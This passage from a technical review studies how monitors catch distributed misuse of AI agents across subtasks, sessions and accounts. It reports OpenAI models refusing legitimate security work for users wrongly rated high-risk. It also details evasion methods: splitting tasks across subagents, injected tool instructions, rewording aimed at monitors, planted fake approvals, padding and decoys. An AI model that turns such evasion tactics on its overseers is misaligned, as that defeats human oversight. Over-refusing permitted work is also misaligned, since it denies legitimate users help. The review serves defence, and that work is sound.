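Nearly all the other first flags came before the window, and at most 3% came after it. This is partly because the monitor that judges intent also scores the user's messages, so it often flags a request just before the agent agrees to it. When it could flag only agent messages, the share of its first flags that fell in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

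Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 early flags by hand. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for somebody's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, where the label had put the start of the harm too late, and one was on a step with nothing suspicious about it. An operator who mainly wants to stop attacks has little reason to mind most of these flags. They are a bigger problem if a flag leads to a ban, because a reviewer who sees only an unsent draft has weaker grounds for banning someone.

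The 10% limit is far too loose for a large service. The first three monitors in the table, each tested on split-up attacks and on injected instructions, give six combinations. Even with a 2% limit, five of the six had no usable threshold because too many harmless runs got the maximum score.

### Malicious text that the agent doesn't act on

Whether a monitor judges intent or actions hardly affects recall on split-up attacks, but it matters a lot when an outsider plants an instruction in a tool result. A monitor that rates how malicious the tasks are taken together detects the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeys it, and its AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The same model reached 0.985 when it read the same history but rated only the agent's latest action. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.80, and giving it a list of harms written for the benchmark didn't help. Its categories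 describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that follows instructions its user didn't give.

The runs that end in refusal test the same weakness with split-up tasks. Each run copies an attack up to some point, and then the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged intent from the full history flagged 82% to 99% of the runs on nearly all the models. They typically scored the refusal message itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. Such monitors apparently treat a refusal that cites suspected fraud as confirmation of the fraud.

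Monitors that judged the agent's actions almost never flagged the refusal. On most models, they still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, always before the first harmful step, so probably for the same kind of preparation that triggered the early flags. Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives because the agent was about to refuse anyway. That is reasonable when deciding whether to stop the agent. But the user did ask for something harmful, and someone deciding whether to review the account would want to know that.

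### Orchestrators and subagents

In many agent systems, an orchestrator plans the task and gives parts of it to subagents, which return their results. Developers like this arrangement because it leaves the orchestrator more room for planning. In the framework in *Orchestral AI* (2026), for example, a subagent can open dozens of irrelevant files and return only the essential information to its parent. A monitor therefore can't see everything that happened by reading any single agent's record.

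| Monitor placed on | What it reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One subagent | The subtask and that subagent's actions | The purpose of the task and the other subtasks |
| The orchestrator | The user's request, every subtask and every returned result | What the subagents did to get those results |
| All agents together | Every message in order of time | The work of agents that another company runs |

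An orchestrator can split a harmful task simply by telling each subagent only what it needs to know, much as Kothamasu and colleagues did deliberately. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor that sees only one subagent is then as limited as one that reads single messages. They consider the orchestrator's record the natural place to monitor, because every subtask passes through the orchestrator.

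The size of the subtasks also matters. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined a system in which GPT-5 planned the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer's screen and keyboard. All 80 tasks had led to unsafe outcomes in earlier runs. When the planner could hand over only two steps at a time, it issued about ten tiny instructions, such as "type username". With a limit of twenty steps, it described the whole job in a single instruction. Larger subtasks consistently made the planner refuse more often. They also led it to replace malicious subtasks with safe ones or stop before an irreversible step, which it never did with tiny instructions. The study measured the planner's own behavior, but an outside monitor would probably also find one complete description easier to judge than ten tiny instructions.

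The monitor therefore needs to judge the plan before the subagents start and the combined result after they finish. Suppose one subagent finds out where a person lives, another when that person leaves for work, and a third what car they drive. A plan to "research this person" may look ordinary and each answer may be public, yet the finished report would help somebody follow them. A web page can also hijack a subagent while it carries out a harmless plan, and the parent would see only a summary with no sign of the hijacking.

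Before delegating a subtask, auto mode in the coding agent Claude Code checks whether it matches what the user wants, and it runs another check when the subagent finishes, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic also runs its usual checks on tool calls inside each subagent. The check before delegation is important because the orchestrator takes the place of the user in a subagent's record. A monitor that treated the orchestrator's instructions as the user's own would approve whatever a hijacked orchestrator asked for.

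Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company made these checks standard on most of its plans in August 2026 and extended them to most Claude apps that autumn. When a check blocks an action, the session continues and Claude looks for another way to do the job. One software team quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, so ending a session at its first denial would have cut short roughly one in ten of the team's sessions. The 10% figure includes correct denials, so it is not a false positive rate.

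### Cost, length and text written to mislead the monitor

Rereading the history makes the cost grow with the square of a run's length. In a run of 100 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once reads 20,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after each message reads

$$200 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 1{,}010{,}000$$

tokens, about fifty times as many. Running it only when the agent acts reduces this, and so does reusing the computation for text that hasn't changed. Delay can matter as much as money. THRD takes 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, and the history judge accounts for 63% to 78% of that.

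Longer reasoning doesn't always improve a monitor enough to justify the extra tokens. Pramod and colleagues had four monitor prompts reason step by step before giving a score, which made the output 38 to 113 times longer. The reasoning raised the AUC on split-up attacks by 0.013 to 0.036 on Gemma 4 and lowered it by 0.004 to 0.024 on Qwen3.6. Auto mode uses a quick filter to clear most actions with a single token, and only the actions it flags get a longer examination. This saves a lot of computation, but an attack that the filter clears is never examined further.

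Small models can detect some kinds of attack well. In the Oxford benchmark, a model with two billion parameters that read the full history still had an AUC of at least 0.90 on split-up attacks. But on injected instructions, the AUC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with two billion.

Joint reading seems to resist padding better than averaging does. When Pramod and colleagues mixed harmless requests into the attacks, recall fell by only one to five percentage points. But those runs averaged 42 messages, and padding an attack with thousands could lower recall further. Selecting quotations is one way to handle very long runs. In the benchmark, one call to the model picks at least five passages that bear on the agent's behaviour, and another call judges only those passages and the user's first message. An attacker can then target the first call,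 because the second judges nothing that the first leaves out.

A monitor that reads text can also be misled by it. Pramod and colleagues took attacks that the monitor had caught and had Gemma 4 rewrite the agent's commentary and any injected instructions, without changing the agent's actions. Gemma 4 got up to five attempts per attack and could see why the monitor had flagged the previous attempt. It succeeded on 5 of 40 injection attacks and 2 of 40 split-up attacks against the monitor that judged intent. Against the monitor that judged actions, with thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate, it succeeded on no injection attacks and one split-up attack.

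This probably understates the danger, because the rewriter could not change the actions, and an attacker who can choose them has far more freedom. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to fit an innocent explanation. At a 1% false positive rate, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials. Pramod and colleagues also cite work in which an AI agent got past several different monitors by putting instructions for the monitor into its own output.

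In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier that approves tool calls doesn't see the text that an attacker is most likely to have influenced. It sees the user's messages and the calls themselves, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' output. A separate probe screens the tools' output for injected instructions. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to influence the classifier, but the classifier also loses context that might show that an odd-looking call is legitimate. Removing this text doesn't protect against decomposition attacks, because the attacker writes the user's messages, which the classifier still sees.

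## Keeping evidence across one user's sessions

A monitor that reads whole conversations still has no evidence from earlier ones when the user opens a new one. *The Violation State* (2026) tested this in ChatGPT with 30 sessions that each broke its copyright rules. After a violation, ChatGPT stayed strict for the rest of the session, but every new session began with no warning or extra scrutiny. OpenAI may have had slower account-level checks that the test was too short to trigger.

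The simplest remedy is to show the monitor everything the user has ever sent, but rereading it all soon takes too much compute, as it does in a long agent run. The history also stops fitting in the context window of smaller monitors, since a 32,000-token window holds only about 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

The operator therefore has to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter. A question about web hosting may look suspicious only a week later, when the same user asks for a fake password-reset email. Azarafrooz describes keeping a message as a bet that it will connect with a future one.

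### Recent messages or suspicious ones

Brown and colleagues compared keeping a user's latest prompts with keeping the most suspicious ones. For realistic attacks, they needed questions that a weak model can't answer and a strong model refuses to answer. They had GPT-4.1 write more dangerous versions of questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with weapons or hacking. They kept a question if several strong models with few safeguards agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and two weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions and a smaller set on cybersecurity.

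GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Splitting each question into harmless parts and having a weak model combine the answers raised it to 50.6%.

In the monitoring tests, the harmful prompts were parts of these questions, and the harmless prompts were parts of original WMDP questions, which the models answer without refusing. Both kinds deal with similar technical subjects, so telling them apart is much harder than telling attackers from people who want recipes. Even after training, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of only 0.76 on single prompts in this test.

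A rolling window shows the monitor the user's last 30 or so prompts. This worked well when every second prompt was harmful, but an attacker can defeat it by sending more harmless prompts between the harmful ones. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a window of 30 contains no harmful prompt about 74% of the time.

Brown and colleagues therefore tried a buffer that keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history. A second model reads these together and decides whether the user is harmful. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, four of them harmful, and harmful prompts score on average one standard deviation higher than harmless ones (an AUC of 0.76). The table gives the average number of harmful prompts that reach the second model.

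| History | Rolling window of 30 | Buffer of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 harmful, 396 harmless | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 harmful, 3,996 harmless | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The buffer does much better than the window, but padding still pushes harmful prompts out of it. It also relies on harmful prompts scoring higher than harmless ones. In a well-made decomposition attack they may not, and the buffer then keeps 30 of the 400 prompts more or less at random, like the window. The attacker can also fill the slots with decoys, as with any rule that keeps only the highest-scoring prompts.

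With the buffer, the AUC for Llama-3-70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The smaller Llama Guard 3 improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer seems to need a model that can connect the prompts. Part of the gain may come from scoring users instead of single prompts. The 0.76 is for single prompts and the 0.79 is for users, and a user's prompts together provide more evidence than one prompt. If half of a user's 30 prompts are harmful and the scores are independent, adding up the scores would give an AUC of about 0.97. The sum does much worse when only a few of the prompts are harmful, which is the case the buffer is meant for.

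The results on dilution are harder to interpret. At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful users, between 13% and 19% of the buffer's flags were correct, whether one prompt in ten was harmful or one in 4,000. (The paper lists the other 81% to 87% as false positive rates, but they are shares of the flags, not of the harmless users.) This steady precision may not show that the buffer resists dilution, because the simulated users had sent only 10 to 400 prompts each. At one in 4,000, most of the "harmful" users would have sent no harmful prompt, so a monitor that flags 90% of them must be flagging nearly everybody. Unless these tests used longer histories, the 17% precision at that dilution is roughly the share of simulated users who counted as harmful, and precision at milder dilution is hardly better.

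A monitor can also keep groups of related messages, so that a harmless-looking piece can stay in memory alongside a suspicious one. AdvGuard, the system in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), does this within a session to catch people who extract a model's hidden instructions bit by bit. It links related queries, keeps the 20 riskiest groups, and drops the others, starting with the least recently used. An attacker who works slowly can wait until AdvGuard drops the group containing their earlier queries.

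### An inventory of what the user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records what a user has obtained rather than what the user has said. Experts first list the components of each attack they are worried about. For phishing, these could be a login page that captures passwords, the text of an email, code for sending it, and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks the components it contains.

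| | Login page | Email text | Sending code | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row applies the any rule to each column, so a component counts if at least one session produced it. A k-of-n rule then decides about the user. If three of the four components are enough, the operator flags this user after session 5. In symbols, let $v_j$ be the row for session $j$ and $T$ the set of components of one listed attack. The operator flags the user if

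$$V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_m, \qquad \sum_{c \in T} V_c \ge k$$

for any attack on the list.

Harmless sessions such as session 2 can't lower the count, so adding them doesn't help the attacker. A false excuse helps less than usual, because the model that marks the components doesn't read the user's messages. Setting $k$ below $n$ allows for components that the attacker got elsewhere or that the model missed. If the model recognises each of five components 80% of the time, it finds all five in only 33% of attacks but at least three in 94%.

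To get attacks for the test, Isak and Dressman had nine models work on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. They gave each model the same subtasks in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination. A run counted as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded with all the subtasks in one prompt, 26% with the subtasks spread over the turns of a conversation, and 37.4% with a new session for each subtask. Splitting the work made little difference to the success rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the work was spread over sessions.

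They then compared three detectors on 336 cases. The harmless cases came from real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks.

| What the detector uses | Attacks caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most relevant messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The inventory | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. The inventory beats the 20 messages by only three percentage points, or about five attacks if half of the cases were attacks. Under the same assumption, the inventory flagged roughly 3.6% of harmless cases. If one user in 10,000 is hostile, that rate means nearly 500 false alarms for each real one. The number could be lower in ordinary use, which is probably easier to clear than failed attacks.

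Isak and Dressman also copied one session of each attack up to 25 times, to see whether the copies would push the other sessions out of the 20 slots. Recall fell from 59% to 43% with the 20 messages and from 73% to 66% with the inventory. The decline was uneven, and at fifteen copies the 20 messages did better than the inventory, at 71% against 62%. In principle, copies can't change an inventory, so its movement between 62% and 73% suggests how noisy the figures are. Even so, the drop to 43% is consistent with copies filling the slots. Removing near-duplicates before choosing the 20 messages would probably prevent most of the drop.

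Adding harmless sessions hardly affected any of the three detectors, although the paper's introduction says it weakened the one with 20 messages. Padding did far more damage to the monitors that Brown and colleagues tested. One likely reason is the choice of padding. A filter that looks for messages about phishing easily discards a chat about holiday plans, but it would be less reliable at discarding legitimate questions about email servers.

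The inventory's main weakness is that it can't detect an attack no expert has described, so the 75% applies only to known attacks. Isak and Dressman compare the inventory to signature-based detection, which antivirus programs use to find known malware. They suggest finding new entries automatically but haven't tried it. A longer list also gives each harmless user more chances to match an entry.

Ignoring the user's stated purpose can also make legitimate work look like an attack. A company that teaches employees to recognise phishing needs a realistic login page, a convincing email and somewhere to host the page, so its inventory looks the same as a criminal's. The operator needs other information to tell them apart, such as a contract or proof that the company's clients agreed to the exercise.

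### A filtered history

A history can also be shortened without a list of attacks. Azarafrooz keeps the messages that look unusual for the job an agent is supposed to do. A language model first writes examples of messages that comply with the agent's policy. An embedding model turns each example into a vector, and the filter fits a multidimensional bell curve to the vectors, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A new message with vector $x$ then gets a surprise score and a weight:

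$$s(x) = \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu), \qquad w(x) = \max\big(0,\; s(x) - \tau\big).$$

The cut-off $\tau$ is set so that about 90% of the compliant examples fall below it. The filter drops messages with a weight of zero and stores the rest. If it holds more than 50 entries, it merges two that are close in meaning, favoring pairs with a high combined weight, and keeps mainly the text of the heavier one. The monitor reads what remains, starting with the most surprising message.

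The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 28 harmless histories and 26 attacks spread over many sessions. Half of the harmless histories are ordinary work, and half resemble attacks in their overall pattern, for example a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval. The table compares three ways of using the same language model, before and after the rewriting program softened the wording of the attacks.

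| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | Attack-like harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone, any rule | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The filtered history | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The model that read the complete log still missed attacks. No log filled more than 15% of the context window, so nothing was cut off. The volume of ordinary work seems to have made the suspicious messages look like routine exceptions. A larger context window would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

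The filtered history did best overall. The longest attack history has 40 messages and the memory holds 50, so it never had to merge or evict anything from an attack. The test therefore measures the benefit of removing unsurprising messages, but not how well the method selects which suspicious messages to keep when there are too many to store. The filtered history also had its own prompt, which may account for some of the improvement.

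The filtered history had a smaller advantage over the complete log on the attacks where memory of earlier sessions matters most. After rewriting, 12 of the 26 attacks contained no session that looked harmful by itself. The filtered history caught six of these, and the complete log caught five. Of the other 14 attacks, the filtered history caught 13 and the complete log caught eight. Azarafrooz advises treating all the differences only as indications of direction because the samples are so small.

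Azarafrooz also sketches how a filter could learn what to keep. Let $w_t$ be the weights that it gives to its $K$ slots at step $t$, and $\ell_t$ the losses that those slots turn out to cause. The regret after $T$ steps compares the filter with the best fixed set of weights, chosen in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle w_t, \ell_t\rangle - \min_{w^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle w^*, \ell_t\rangle.$$

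A standard algorithm that lowers the weight of slots with high losses keeps the regret to the order of $\sqrt{T \log K}$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In practice, the filter receives the losses only after a verdict. If the operator never finds out that a user was an attacker, the filter can't adjust its weights for having dropped the wrong message. The best fixed weights may also be poor against an attacker who keeps changing tactics.

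A memory that a language model reads is another place where an attacker can insert text. In some of the benchmark's attacks, the attacker opens a final session to claim that the earlier ones were an authorised security drill and that the reviewer should withdraw the alert. In others, turns that look harmless in their own sessions form an instruction to the monitor when the log combines them. An inventory is less exposed because it combines marks instead of text, but a model still has to read each session to make the marks.

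### Links between actions

An operator can keep a record of the connections between an agent's tool calls instead of the words of the conversation. Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) test this in *FragBench* with attacks based on 24 campaigns from incident reports. Claude split each campaign into 4 to 16 pieces. A program reworded the pieces until a judge that read one prompt at a time accepted them, and a sandbox run checked that the combined attack still worked.

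The detector treats every tool call and every result as an event, and describes it with 121 numbers that encode details such as which tool the agent used and how much data came back. It links events that follow one another in a session, mention the same file or web address, or have nearly identical arguments. A classifier scores each event, and a group of linked events gets the highest score among its events. Taking the highest score is the any rule again, applied to actions that may come from many sessions.

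Across all campaigns, the seven classifiers had F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.) The judge that read single prompts did about as well as chance, but the rewriting program had revised the attacks until that judge passed them. The comparison therefore shows that the links contain information such a judge can't use, but not how often the judge would miss attacks that were not tuned against it.

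The results look much worse for rare attacks. On the campaign with the fewest pieces, the best F1 score was 0.063, even though 94.7% of the classifier's verdicts were correct. Nearly all the events in that test were harmless, so the classifier must have flagged about 5% of harmless events. Given that, an F1 score of 0.063 means only about 3% of its flags were on real attack events. Mehta and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of pieces, which is fair, but real attackers are rare too.

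These scores are per event, but an operator would act on a group or a user. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 5.3% per event means a 66% chance of at least one false positive in a group of 20 events.

The attack records come from agents that really ran the tools, but Claude made up the harmless records, including the tools' output. Mehta and colleagues matched the two sets on several features, such as chain length and file size, but acknowledge that other differences may remain. A classifier that takes the amount of data as one of its inputs could partly be learning to tell real logs from invented ones. Variations of the same campaign could also appear in both the training and the test data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect new kinds of attack.

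An attacker can break the links by using new file names and web addresses in each session. The links between similar arguments are meant to counter this, though thorough rewording would weaken them too. Old links expire to keep the graph from growing without limit, so an attacker can also avoid them by waiting long enough between sessions.

### How long to remember

An inventory that keeps evidence indefinitely will eventually flag heavy users who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an attack has four components, any three of which are enough for a flag, and an ordinary session produces each component independently with a probability of 1%. The table shows how evidence builds up over time under the "any" rule.

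| Harmless sessions so far | Chance that a given component is marked | Chance that the user is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 53% |
| 300 | 95% | 99% |

A web developer who opens several sessions a day could reach 300 sessions within a few months, and would probably produce login pages in far more than 1% of them. Requiring all four components only delays the problem. Old evidence needs to expire or count for less over time, both in the inventory and in any sum of suspicion scores that runs across sessions. The buffer of 30 prompts has a milder version of the same problem, because the 30 most suspicious prompts out of 10,000 will look worse than the 30 most suspicious out of 100, even for a harmless user.

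Marks can expire after a number of sessions or after a length of time. If each mark lasts for 20 sessions, an attacker can clear the record in an afternoon by opening 20 harmless ones. A 30-day limit is a bigger obstacle because the attacker has to wait, but heavy users then collect more accidental marks than light users. An operator could keep the time limit and set a higher threshold for heavy users, but an attacker could then qualify for that threshold by using the system heavily.

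*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured the effect of a longer memory on security alerts from computer logs. Each account or device had a risk total that faded with time. Raising that total's half-life from 1 to 24 hours increased false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day and lowered recall among the ten highest-ranked alerts from 0.56 to 0.33.

A simple calculation suggests why. If harmless events keep adding small amounts of risk at random, a half-life 24 times as long makes the average total 24 times as high and its random variation about five times as large. An attack that is over within an hour adds the same amount with either half-life, so it stands out less with the longer one. The longer memory does make an attack spread over a week easier to detect, because more of its pieces are still in the total when the last one arrives. The study recommends keeping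 the main memory short and running a separate detector with a longer horizon for slow attacks.

Long memories also reduce users' privacy, and how much depends on what the operator stores. A buffer of the most suspicious prompts is a collection of the most sensitive things a person has typed, which for a harmless user may well be questions about drugs, an illness or a violent partner. An inventory stores a row of ones and zeros, which reveals much less if it leaks, but a record that a harmless web developer "has obtained three of four components of a phishing attack" is still damaging.

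Deleting the text and keeping only the marks would protect users best, but it would make mistakes hard to correct. A reviewer who sees a mark for "login page" can't check whether the page was for phishing or for the user's own shop. When experts add a new attack to the list, the operator also can't search old sessions for its components. One compromise is to keep a short excerpt for each mark and delete it when the mark expires. The reviewer can then check the evidence behind a flag, but the operator still can't detect newly listed attacks in old sessions.

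## Linking evidence across accounts

Each of these memories belongs to one account, so an attacker who opens a second account starts with a clean record, and some attackers open thousands. Anthropic found that over ten days the Chinese AI company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot used at least some of the answers to train its models, a practice called distillation. The traffic averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, no more than an ordinary user might send, so a limit on each account would have caught almost none of it.

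To judge a campaign as a whole, the operator first has to work out which items belong to it. Suppose 20 accounts send two items each, and attack items score one standard deviation higher than harmless ones. The table shows how far the sum of the scores rises above its normal level, depending on which items the operator adds up.

| Items in the sum | Attack items | Harmless items | Standard deviations above normal |
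|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| The whole campaign and nothing else | 40 | 0 | 6.3 |
| The campaign and some similar work | 40 | 360 | 2.0 |
| The campaign and a large share of all traffic | 40 | 9,960 | 0.4 |

With the right group, weak evidence becomes overwhelming. With nine harmless items for every attack item, most of that advantage is gone.

To find the group, the operator needs something other than the scores to connect the items, such as similar content or a shared payment card. Collecting the highest scores isn't enough, because even among a million harmless items, the top 40 score about four standard deviations above average and would always look like a campaign.

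### Grouping requests by content

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by content while the traffic is live. Several of them had also tested the buffer of suspicious prompts for a single user, and the new monitor keeps a similar buffer for each topic instead of each account. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation or agent run, gives it a score from 0 to 1.
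2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector $e_t$. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster and chooses the closest, $j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j\rangle$. If even that one is too far away, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The text and its score go into the cluster's buffer, unless the buffer already has a copy.
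5. If a trigger fires, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious texts in the buffer, whichever accounts they came from, and allows or refuses the request. If the trigger doesn't fire, the request goes through.

The trigger can fire because the new request scores high, though not high enough for an outright refusal. It can also fire because of what the cluster already holds. Let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the scores in the buffer. The second condition is then

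$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} \ge T \quad\text{and}\quad s_{(k)} \ge m,$$

where $T$ and $m$ are thresholds that Brown and colleagues tuned on separate data. Take $k = 5$, $T = 2.5$ and $m = 0.3$ as an example. Five texts that each score 0.55 add up to 2.75 and fire the trigger, although none of them would get a second look alone. Three texts at 0.9 and two at 0.1 add up to 2.9 but don't fire it, because the fifth score is below 0.3. The minimum keeps a few alarming texts from putting a whole topic under review.

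This is the top-few rule applied to a topic, so harmless requests on a popular topic will eventually fill the five places by chance. If 1% of them score 0.5 or more, about 500 requests are enough to reach the threshold of 2.5. After that, every new request in the cluster goes to the language model unless the operator raises the threshold or discards old texts.

The language model reads contexts together here, but only those the trigger sends it, and the trigger depends on scores for single contexts. If every piece of an attack scores like ordinary work, the model may never receive the pieces together.

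Clustering groups similar texts, but the parts of one harmful task can be very different. In a phishing attack, the fake login page resembles other web pages, and the email that links to it resembles other marketing emails. Brown and colleagues assume that the subtasks of an attack inherit subtle common features from its goal. That seems plausible when every subtask concerns the same program and files, but less so for phishing.

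The method needs little enough computation for live use because it compares each request only with the cluster centres. With a million stored texts in 10,000 clusters, that takes 10,000 comparisons. Searching all the stored texts would take a million comparisons, and regrouping them from scratch would take about a trillion.

### Tests on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack that works much like the 2025 espionage campaign. An orchestrator receives the goal, describes each subtask as routine engineering, and gives it to a subagent that gets no other information. The orchestrator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and the subagents ran on the stronger GPT-5.2. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On ten hard tasks, the orchestrator solved none alone and 37% with ten subagents. It solved 40% when it didn't disguise the subtasks, so hiding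 the goal reduced the success rate only slightly. With twenty subagents the success rate fell to 20%, which suggests that dividing the work too far makes the attack less successful.

The researchers mixed these attacks into recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats, with either ten or a hundred harmless conversations for each attack conversation. The standard monitor and the stateful one both used GPT-4.1-mini. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and the false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

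| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better than the standard monitor in every comparison, and at 85% recall it refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations. But Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. In a busier stream, each cluster contains more requests from unrelated users, so more high scores occur by chance. The standard monitor doesn't have this problem because it scores each conversation separately.

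Even a ratio of a hundred harmless conversations to each hostile one makes the monitor look better than it would in practice. If one conversation in 10,000 were hostile, refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would mean 147 mistaken refusals for every hostile conversation, and the clusters would contain a far larger share of harmless text than they did in the test.

In Brown and colleagues' test, a monitor that read one context at a time still caught 75% of the campaigns, so many of them contained at least one piece that looked suspicious by itself. Their description of standard monitors as structurally blind to distributed misuse is therefore too strong for the attack they tested. The test shows that pooling helps when the evidence in each piece is weak, but it is much less informative about attacks whose pieces contain no evidence at all.

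The stateful monitor also detected attacks earlier on average. With a hundred harmless conversations per attack conversation, the paper's measure of time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the standard one. This measure counts missed campaigns at their full length, and at these settings the stateful monitor missed 15% of campaigns while the standard one missed 32%. Part of the gain therefore comes from catching more campaigns.

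About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, and the rest had to wait for the language model. These delays probably fall mostly on people whose work looks suspicious.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers then spent two months trying to break successive versions of the monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the scores and cluster assignments, so they knew far more than a real attacker would, and they could also erase the monitor's memory.

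One of the two weaknesses they found was that changing names and vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that none filled quickly enough to trigger a review. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The weakness suggests that shared names had helped to group an attack's requests in the same cluster.

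The other weakness was that ambiguous texts stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and kept causing false alarms about honest users. The final version removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious texts. Neither change makes old evidence expire, so an ambiguous text with a high score can still count against unrelated users long afterwards.

Some red-teamers wrote fake approvals and fake monitor results into their conversations to mislead the language model that reads across accounts. The defence caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they did this (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which a red-teamer split a task within one conversation.

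The monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People looking for a jailbreak try one variant after another, often under new user names, and the variants are similar enough to land in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when it had more related text from other sessions, whereas more text from the same conversation stopped helping after about 8,000 tokens. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a similar signal, near-duplicates of requests the system has already refused.

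Clustering works better on repeated attempts than on decomposed tasks, because variants of one request resemble each other. However, the red-teamers could work in isolated copies of the monitor's memory, which probably contained little harmless text to obscure their attempts, so the monitor might catch fewer of them on a busy service.

### Who suffers from a wrong link

People who do similar work for legitimate reasons are the most likely to share a cluster with an attacker. When somebody publishes a new software flaw, security teams at hundreds of companies may test their own systems for it on the same day. Thirty students may try the same hacking exercise, each from a separate account.

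The instructions to the language model make this worse. They treat matching offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, stronger than repetition within one session. This is correct for an attacker with thirty accounts, but it mistakes similar work by thirty students in a class for misuse. The instructions do tell the model not to refuse merely because a text mentions vulnerabilities or hacking competitions. They also warn that the policy can block legitimate defensive work and "may itself cause harm through false positives".

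The measured false positive rates don't show how often this would happen, because the harmless traffic was a general mix of coding and web tasks. The overall rate can be low even when the rate among defenders is very high, as happened with chemists under the counting rules.

A wrong link is also harder to correct than an ordinary false flag, because the evidence against a user includes other people's conversations, which the operator can't show to the user without violating those people's privacy. Users can't prevent wrong links by wording their own requests more carefully. An attacker could deliberately cause one by sending suspicious requests that resemble a rival team's work until that team's cluster comes under review.

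In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a related approach for its own models. It says it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and gave its monitoring more context on high-risk users. The model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from those users, a behaviour that OpenAI trained into it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). A researcher whom OpenAI wrongly rates as high-risk would therefore also lose help with legitimate work. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate activity, including defensive security work, but doesn't give a rate.

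### Identifiers that join accounts

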